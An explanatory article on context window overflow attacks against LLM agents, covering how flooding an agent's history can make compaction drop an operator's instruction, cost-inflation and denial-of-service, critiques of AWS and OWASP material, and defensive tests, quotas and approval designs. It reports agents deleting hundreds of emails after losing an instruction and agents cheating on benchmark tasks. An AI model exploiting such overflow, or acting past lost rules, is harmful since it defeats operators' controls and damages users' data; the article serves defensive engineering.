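If the harness drops or summarises older messages, a person who sends enough new text can push out an earlier instruction. Suppose a manager tells an accounts agent not to pay a supplier until a dispute is settled. The supplier then emails hundreds of pages of genuine delivery notes, the harness compacts the history, and the summary leaves out the manager's instruction. When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the agent pays it.

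This differs from prompt injection, which adds an instruction to the input to make the model behave in ways the operator didn't intend. Overflow removes an instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in the delivery notes. The supplier can't count on the result, though, without knowing what the harness drops or what the summary keeps.

Volume also raises costs, because an agent resends its history with every call. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, in which the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the session costs about $25 and ten sessions cost about $250, although no single request is large enough to trigger a limit.

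Finally, an attacker can stop a service by sending it too much input. Refusing oversized input is the safest way to protect an agent's instructions, but if the harness leaves an oversized attachment in the history, every later call fails too. One sender could block a shared support agent this way until someone removes the attachment.

### The two AWS demonstrations

The AWS post that introduced the term contains two examples of deliberate overflow. In the first, a system that evaluates error messages receives a long, unrelated error message, followed by a false statement that Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, is a compute engine. The model repeats the false statement in its reply, and Gucu attributes this to overflow.

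The model could easily have repeated the statement without any overflow, since it was the last thing in the prompt. The prompt printed in the post is about 2,000 characters long, which would fill about half of a 4,096-token window even at one token per character. The real prompt may have been longer, or the application may have had a very low limit, but the post gives no model, limit or token count. It also doesn't show a system prompt for this example, so readers can't tell which instruction the overflow was supposed to have removed.

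The second example puts about 50,000 characters of filler between an ordinary question and a request for the names of other users. That is between 12,500 and 50,000 tokens, enough to overflow some windows but not a 200,000-token window. Gucu labels the example "Common prompt injection using long prompting", and the request could have had the same effect without the filler.

The model answered with a table of five names, which the post presents as sensitive information from the model's training data. The first is John Doe, and the other four have the surnames Smith, Johnson, Williams and Brown, the four most common in the United States. A model with no user data would probably invent a similar table, and the post doesn't compare the names with any real list of users.

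The explanation also doesn't show how the model could gain access to a customer database, since overflow only removes text. Overflow could remove a rule against revealing data already in the input, which is a real risk, but the example includes neither such a rule nor such data. To demonstrate a leak, a tester could add a fictional customer with a very unusual name to the data and check whether that name appears in the answer.

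Gucu calls the examples illustrations and says she kept them basic, so it would be unfair to judge them as experiments. Still, they can't support the claim that overflow caused either result.

### What a controlled test would need

The same post advises developers to test prompts of different lengths, some that fit and some that don't. The main thing missing from both examples is a shorter prompt for comparison.

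Suppose an application drops the oldest text once the input exceeds 8,000 tokens, and the oldest text includes a harmless rule, such as ending every reply with a reference number. The tester sends the same request with different amounts of filler, 50 times at each length, and counts the replies that break the rule. These invented results show what each explanation would predict:

| Cause of the broken rule | 1,000 tokens | 7,900 tokens | 8,100 tokens |
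|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Context rot | 5% | 40% | 41% |
| Overflow | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The comparison between 7,900 and 8,100 tokens matters most, because 200 extra tokens should make little difference unless they cause the harness to drop something. If the developer controls the limit, an even better test is to send the same 8,100 tokens with the limit at 8,000 and again at 9,000, so that only the truncation changes.

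The test should also include runs with nothing hostile in the request. If the rule still fails only above the limit, an injected instruction can't be the cause. The tester also needs a log of the input the model actually received. For example, if the service refused the oversized request and the application then sent a shorter one, the answer came from an input that fit within the limit.

### Size limits and quotas

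Gucu recommends enforcing size limits with ordinary code instead of instructions to the model. An instruction to ignore overlong messages is useless if the overflow removes it, and the operator is already paying for the input by the time the model reads the instruction.

The code should apply the limit to the whole assembled input after tokenization. A character limit is easy to get around because unusual spelling or formatting can raise the number of tokens in a text of the same length.

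A limit on message size stops one message from filling the window, but not a thousand short ones, and it doesn't protect against an injected instruction of a dozen words.

Separate quotas for each source deal with the accumulation. This is one way to divide a 200,000-token window:

| Source | Quota in tokens |
|---|---|
| Operator's rules and tool definitions | 15,000 |
| User's messages | 25,000 |
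| Retrieved documents | 30,000 |
| Tool results, including emails and web pages | 80,000 |
| Model's own messages | 18,000 |
| Output | 32,000 |

With these quotas, the supplier's delivery notes can't push out the manager's instruction, because the harness shortens or rejects tool results once they together reach 80,000 tokens. The notes can still crowd out other emails, so an email agent also needs a quota for each sender. Someone with many addresses can get around the sender quotas, but not the quota for all tool results. The attack may then delay some emails or cause them to be missed, but the agent still has its rules.

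AWS recommends in its later guidance that operators truncate unessential data as the window fills up. This is risky if the harness treats old text as unessential, because an attacker can then get any instruction cut by sending more text. It is safer to cut from whichever source has exceeded its quota.

### Protected rules, budgets and alerts

The operator's rules belong in the system prompt or in a pinned store that the harness adds back after compaction. The store should accept rules only from the operator and the user. If a program that extracts rules automatically also reads incoming emails, an attacker can get a sentence pinned, and the harness will then include it in every model call.

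Protecting a rule ensures that the model receives it, but the model may still disobey it. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders of OWASP's project: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They recommend designing the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. In the accounts example, the payment program could keep its own list of blocked suppliers and refuse the payment whatever the model requests.

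Budgets limit the cost of an attack. In a simulation by the security company Forcepoint, described by SC Media, a research agent used a source that kept returning more "related topics". Without a budget, the agent stopped only when it reached the demonstration's cap of 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deeply tasks could branch and an automatic cutoff, it made one call and spent $0.02.

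Forcepoint chose the price per call used in the simulation and had not seen this attack in the real world. The simulation also doesn't show whether the protected agent could still do useful research, since an agent that stops after one call costs little to run but isn't much help. Developers should base such limits on the number of calls that ordinary successful tasks take.

Alerts help with attacks that stay within the limits. Gucu suggests alarms for sudden increases in requests and for unusual input, and AWS later added alerts for a window that is nearly full. Long agent tasks routinely fill the window, so an alert based only on how full it is would go off constantly. It is probably more useful to send an alert when one outside sender supplies most of the day's tokens. Alerts can't replace quotas, because an agent can do a lot before someone responds.

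### How much an error message should reveal

Gucu advises developers to tell users that a prompt is too long without disclosing the size of the window, and to remove detailed errors before putting a system into production. She is concerned that an attacker could use such details to work out the size of the window or the system prompt. If a user sends 1,200 tokens and the error shows a total of 9,200, the application must have added the other 8,000.

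Meiri (2026) offers some indirect support for this caution, warning in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers may map an application's tools, permissions and refusals before they attack. Meiri doesn't mention window sizes, and works for Akamai, which sells a product to detect such probing.

Secrecy offers limited protection, however, because model providers publish their context windows, and even an error without numbers tells the sender that the message was too long. Someone can find an application's limit by trying enough messages of different lengths, though a cap on rejected requests would slow this down.

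Vague error messages also make accidental overflows harder to fix. Without a token count like the one in Oracle's message, a developer may not be able to tell which part of the input is too long.

Separate quotas remove most of this conflict. An application can tell users that each message may contain up to 10,000 tokens without revealing anything about the system prompt. The harness can record the full token count for each source in a log that only the developers can read. If hidden text caused the overflow, the application can give the user a reference number to pass on to the developers.

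### How AWS and OWASP classify the risk

AWS's threat guidance covers context window overflow under its own heading, separate from indirect prompt injection and agent vulnerabilities. That section deals mainly with attackers who make a model forget its instructions. The guidance describes no incident or test of such an attack.

OWASP has treated overflow mainly as a way to waste computing resources, and has changed its classification twice. In its earlier list, OWASP covered "Model Denial of Service" under *LLM04* and described manipulation of the context window as an emerging major concern. Four of the entry's six examples involved filling or exceeding the window, and OWASP advised developers to base input limits on the window's size.

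Sauter's *Beyond DoS* explains that OWASP replaced that entry in its 2025 list with a broader one, "Unbounded Consumption", which also covers runaway bills and the copying of models. Overflow is only one of seven examples in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, and the advice on input refers simply to "reasonable size limits".

According to both entries, inputs longer than the window consume excessive resources. This is somewhat misleading, because a server that rejects an oversized input doesn't run the model on it, and one that truncates the input processes no more than a full window. An input that just fits usually uses the most resources, and the earlier list also included that case.

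OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. "Unbounded Consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the entry as reframed around unequal costs and the resources that reasoning models use. In a personal blog post, *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption*, jj900314 (2026) writes that the entry now names "Large-Context Abuse" as a risk. This seems to be the closest match for deliberate overflow.

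The higher rank is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common. Help Net Security reports that practitioners' votes accounted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for the other 25%, and that this entry rose because of the votes.

A team that relies on this entry alone will probably limit input and spending but may never check whether the model still receives its rules. OWASP's project leaders also say that the list covers a model as one component of an application. Once the model has tools and a memory between sessions, the risk belongs in a separate list, the OWASP Agentic Top 10. A team responsible for a system like the accounts agent therefore needs to consult both lists.

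## Testing an agent for overflow and limiting what it can do

Five tests can show a team whether its own agent loses text or instructions at the limit, which reading both lists can't. They are best run in the order below, because a fault in an early test makes the later results hard to interpret.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests just below, at and just above the limit | The first two get complete answers, and the oversized one gets an error or a reported cut before any tool runs | A normal-looking answer based on part of the oversized request |
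| A fact given early and asked for later | The exact fact, or an admission that it is missing followed by a lookup | An invented value |
| A standing instruction, enough work to force compaction, then a request that would break the instruction | No forbidden tool call in any run, while permitted actions still work | One forbidden call, even if the agent also asks for confirmation |
| An oversized tool result with the evidence at its end | Valid data with a note of what is missing, after which the agent fetches the rest | A conclusion drawn from the first part alone |
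| An answer cut off during a tool call | No tool runs, the log records the cut, and a retry leads to a single action | Part of the call runs, or the harness stores the reply as complete |

The tester should first replace every tool that sends, pays or deletes with a copy that only records the call. Lowering the harness's limit to, say, 20,000 tokens makes most tests much cheaper.

Some tests don't need a model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes 30 design decisions and a test for each, based mainly on building a desktop harness called Crewroom. Most of the tests use a scripted provider, a program that stands in for the model and returns prepared replies. When Joshi applied the resulting checklist to Crewroom, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. One developer's assessment of one harness can't show how common such faults are, but it suggests they are easy to miss.

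### Running the tests

If the limit is 20,000 tokens and 2,000 are reserved for output, the length test uses inputs of 17,900, 18,000 and 18,100 tokens. Each input starts with one code word and ends with another, and the tester asks for both. The tester should build inputs of each length from one long message, many short ones and a tool result, because a harness may check only the user's message. Gucu expects an oversized prompt to produce an error or, worse, a nonsensical answer. A fluent answer that omits the first code word is worse still, because nobody would notice the loss in ordinary use.

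The early fact should be arbitrary, such as a storeroom code of 7315, and should change with every run so that the agent can't guess it. The tester asks for it before the first compaction, after the first and after the third. If the agent fails before the first compaction, context rot is a likely cause. The tester should also try every way users can supply information. In Joshi's harness, a decision made by clicking an option disappeared in compaction because the harness had stored it as a tool result, and attachments shrank to the word "[image]".

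Chen's design for testing a standing instruction is worth copying. The tester makes the same request without the rule, with the rule in the full history, after compaction, and after compaction with the rule pinned. If the agent refuses even without the rule, the request can't be used to detect a lost rule. A program should grade the arguments of the tool call, not what the agent writes about it.

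This test needs histories of realistic length. Wang and colleagues found that summaries keep more rules from short histories than from long ones, so a harness tested with a lowered limit could pass and then fail in use. At $10 per million input tokens, summarising 100 histories of 100,000 tokens costs about $100, plus the charge for output tokens.

The decisive record comes last in the oversized result, and no other tool should reveal it. If another tool does, the agent may reach the right answer by that route, as the agent did in Sehgal and colleagues' study. Repeating the test with the record at the start and in the middle shows whether success depends on position. Joshi also tests empty results, which a model may mistake for a failure, and results that contain passwords, which could end up in the harness's saved copy.

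To test how the agent handles a reply that is cut off, a scripted provider sends half of a deletion request and then stops. It should do this once with a stop reason for the output limit, once with a dropped connection and once with no stop reason. Joshi's harness displayed and stored a reply that had no stop reason as if it were complete. Another useful test is a reply with one complete deletion request followed by a broken one. The agent should run neither.

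Before trusting a passing result, the tester should break the harness on purpose, for example by deleting the rule from the summary, and confirm that the test fails.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

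$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 604 | 0.5% |

The last row is a real result from *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tested a system that turns plain English into an engineering modelling language and found no failures in 604 cases. The paper limits its 0.5% bound to cases like those it tested, and the same caution applies to agents. If an agent follows a rule about email in a hundred test runs, that is little evidence that it will follow a rule about spending.

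An agent that runs 50 times a month and fails 3% of the time has a 78% chance of failing at least once each month.

Chen ran each model 27 times per condition, so GLM-5.1's true failure rate after compaction could be as high as about 10% despite its perfect score. The 27 runs were nine tasks repeated three times, and only 15 of them involved the local rules that compaction mainly affected. With no failures in those 15 runs, the true failure rate on local rules could be as high as 18%. In Chen's other experiment, GLM failed 7% of the time with its own summaries, which is consistent with its perfect score in this one.

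Runs that share a history also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In Wang and colleagues' test, the 100 sessions without a deletion before compaction came from only 20 runs, so they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, rather than 3%. Varying the history, the rule and the wording is therefore better than repeating one conversation 100 times.

Comparing two versions of a harness takes more runs than people tend to expect. If the old version fails in 3 of 10 runs and the new one in none of 10, the improvement could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally reliable, three failures among the 20 runs would all fall in the old version's group about 11% of the time.

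Tests with a scripted provider usually need only one run per case, since the replies are always the same. Tests for timing faults are an exception. Joshi repeats some tests of the stop command 30 times, because a stop may arrive just as a tool is starting.

### What to log

For each model call, the harness should record the token count of each input component (system prompt, tool definitions, history, retrieved text and new input), the output token count and the stop reason. For each compaction, it should record the exact text before and after. For each tool result, it should keep the full result, the text the model received, and the share of the full result that was delivered.

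Measuring the share of fields and records that survive truncation is more useful than measuring the share of characters. In the deployment trace that Sehgal and colleagues studied, truncation kept about 18% of the characters but none of the evidence.

Shortened logs can make a truncation test impossible to interpret. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran coding agents with a 30,000-byte limit on tool output to see whether truncation affected their results. The logs covered nearly 8,000 tool results but kept at most the first 2,000 characters of each. The paper calls the test uninterpretable because the logs don't show whether any result reached the limit.

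Without stop reasons, a developer may fix the wrong thing. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, labelled 849 failures as "selection" errors, although the agent made no tool call in any of them and 838 of the replies had hit the output limit. A developer who took the label to mean that the agent had chosen the wrong tool would have rewritten the tool descriptions when the agent needed a higher output limit.

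Full logs create a privacy problem. AWS advises operators to keep sensitive information out of logs, but an email agent's history is full of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep complete logs for tests that use invented data. In production, the harness can keep the text for a few days with restricted access, and keep the counts and stop reasons for longer.

### Why a good score can hide the loss

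A final-answer score shows whether the agent reached its goal, but not whether it still had its rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes a task in which agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, one of which forbids internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The task scores barely changed despite these omissions.

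The number of missing rules also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitting an average of 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitting 2.7. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

A nearly empty window does not rule out lost text, because its fill level counts only the text that reached the model. If a harness cuts a 100,000-token result to 1,500 tokens, only those 1,500 count. Text can also disappear between parts of an agent. Sehgal and colleagues found that 98 of the 554 subtasks in one set passed nothing to the step that wrote the verdict, and these looked the same as subtasks that had found nothing. A harness should therefore record "found nothing" and "did not report" as different outcomes.

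Sehgal and colleagues argue that the extra work caused by truncated tool results is also hard to see in a run's duration, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. That seems doubtful, since extra tool calls usually require extra model calls. Still, the number of tool calls per finished task is a more direct measure than time, and if it rises while the score stays the same, the tool results are worth inspecting.

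### Limits that work without the model's memory

Even after 100 runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be 3%, which is too high if the agent can empty someone's inbox. The rest of the protection has to come from code that works the same way whether or not the model still has its instructions.

Narrow permissions are the easiest way to limit what an agent can do. AWS recommends giving agents only the access that their tasks require. An agent that only suggests deletions needs permission to read mail but not to change it. With read-only access, the OpenClaw agent could not have deleted Yue's emails, regardless of what compaction removed from its context. The mail tool should also hide the mailbox password from the agent, because an agent with a shell and the password can bypass the tool by contacting the mail service directly.

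If the agent needs to delete items, the tool can move them to a holding folder instead. A separate program empties the folder after 30 days, and the agent has no permission to empty it. The harness can similarly hold outgoing email for ten minutes before sending it. This approach is less useful for payments, which are often hard to reverse.

A cap on how much an agent can delete or spend limits the damage when other safeguards fail. TechRadar reports that Yue's agent deleted or archived more than 200 emails, and a cap of 20 would have prevented about nine-tenths of that. The cap has to apply to emails, not commands, because one command can delete hundreds. The harness should keep the count outside the context, include what any helper agents do, and not reset it after a compaction or restart. An agent may slightly exceed a spending cap, since the exact cost of a call is known only afterwards,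 but the harness can count deletions before it runs them.

Finally, the user needs a stop command that goes straight to the harness, not through the conversation. It should block new model calls and tool calls, withdraw open approval requests and end any running command.

Stopping an agent often goes wrong. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, and the harness immediately showed a message that the command had been aborted. In all three trials, the command kept running and finished its work. A test of the stop command should therefore check whether the files or emails are still there instead of relying on the message. If a remote service has already accepted a batch of work, revoking the agent's access is a useful backup, but it may also come too late.

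### One deletion request, from output to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before deleting them. Compaction removes the instruction to wait. The user then writes "keep going", and the model responds with a tool call to delete 38 emails.

1. The harness waits for the end of the response and checks the stop reason. If the call is incomplete, the harness discards it.
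2. It checks that all 38 emails exist and that the run has not reached its cap of 50 deletions.
3. It looks up the tool in a policy file that the model can't change. The file requires a person's approval for deletions. "Keep going" doesn't count, because only an answer to a specific approval request does.
4. It saves the exact list under a unique number and shows the user the senders and subject lines. Its own warnings, such as "12 of these are unread", come before the model's explanation. Joshi recommends this order because a model can attach a calm reason to a dangerous command.
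5. If the user approves, the harness checks that the list is unchanged, that nobody has already used this approval, and that the user hasn't stopped the run in the meantime.
6. A separate program, which holds the mailbox password, moves the 38 emails to the holding folder and logs each one.
7. The harness tells the model what happened. If the user refused, the result states that a person refused and that the harness deleted nothing. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites the model to retry or look for a workaround.

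If the user never answers, the emails stay where they are. The approval request also gives the user the list of suggestions they asked for, even though the model no longer has the instruction to wait.

The policy file, which holds saved permissions, needs its own tests. Joshi's tests attempt to write to it with every file tool in every mode, and every attempt should fail. Another test saves an approval for one command, changes a single character in the command, and checks that the harness requests approval again.

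### Delay and approval fatigue

Approvals take up the user's time and delay the agent. A user who spends 20 seconds on each of 40 requests a day spends about 13 minutes in total. The agent's delay may be much longer. If a ten-minute job needs five approvals in a row and the user checks their phone once an hour, the job can take about five hours.

People who see too many harmless requests may also stop reading them or turn them off. Joshi saw such requests push someone towards a more permissive mode only once, and gives no figures on how often this happens. The risk is plausible enough to justify limiting the number of requests.

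Reversible actions help most with this. The harness could let the agent move up to 20 emails a day to the holding folder without asking, and request approval only for larger batches or permanent deletion. A single request for 38 emails is less tiresome than 38 separate ones, although a user may skim a long list and miss an important email. If that happens, the user can still restore the email from the holding folder.

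An "always allow" button reduces the number of approval requests. It is fairly safe when it only lets the agent repeat one exact command, but if it covers the whole deletion tool, the agent can make every later deletion without approval, including those the user would have refused.

The harness also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. Of the five harnesses Joshi examined, four wait indefinitely. That is safe, and so is treating a timeout as a refusal, but treating it as approval defeats the purpose of asking. For a job that runs overnight with nobody present, it is better to refuse at once so that the agent can continue with work that needs no approval.

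### What OpenClaw offers

OpenClaw has several of these controls, but according to its *exec approvals* documentation from May 2026, commands on the user's own machine run without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. The documentation's name for this mode is "YOLO".

A June version of OpenClaw's *exec approvals* includes a stricter sample configuration, which users have to set up themselves. It denies commands by default but lets the main agent run those on an approved list. For the main agent's other commands, it asks for approval and denies them if nobody can be asked. Approving commands is also an awkward way to protect an inbox, because the user may not be able to tell from a short script which emails it will delete.

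Approval for individual tool calls suits email better. According to OpenClaw's *plugin permission requests* documentation, a plugin can pause a tool call and ask the user to allow it once, always allow it or deny it. OpenClaw blocks the call if the user denies it, the run ends, or no connected device can show the request. It also blocks the call if the request times out, unless the plugin is set to do otherwise. For actions where lasting permission is unsafe, the documentation recommends offering only "allow once" and "deny", which is the right choice for deleting email.

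These defaults may have changed since the spring. The summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, the October release, mentions full backups but not approvals. Users can check their copy by asking the agent to run a harmless command that isn't on the approved list, such as creating an empty file. If the file appears without an approval prompt, the agent can probably run a harmful command without one too.
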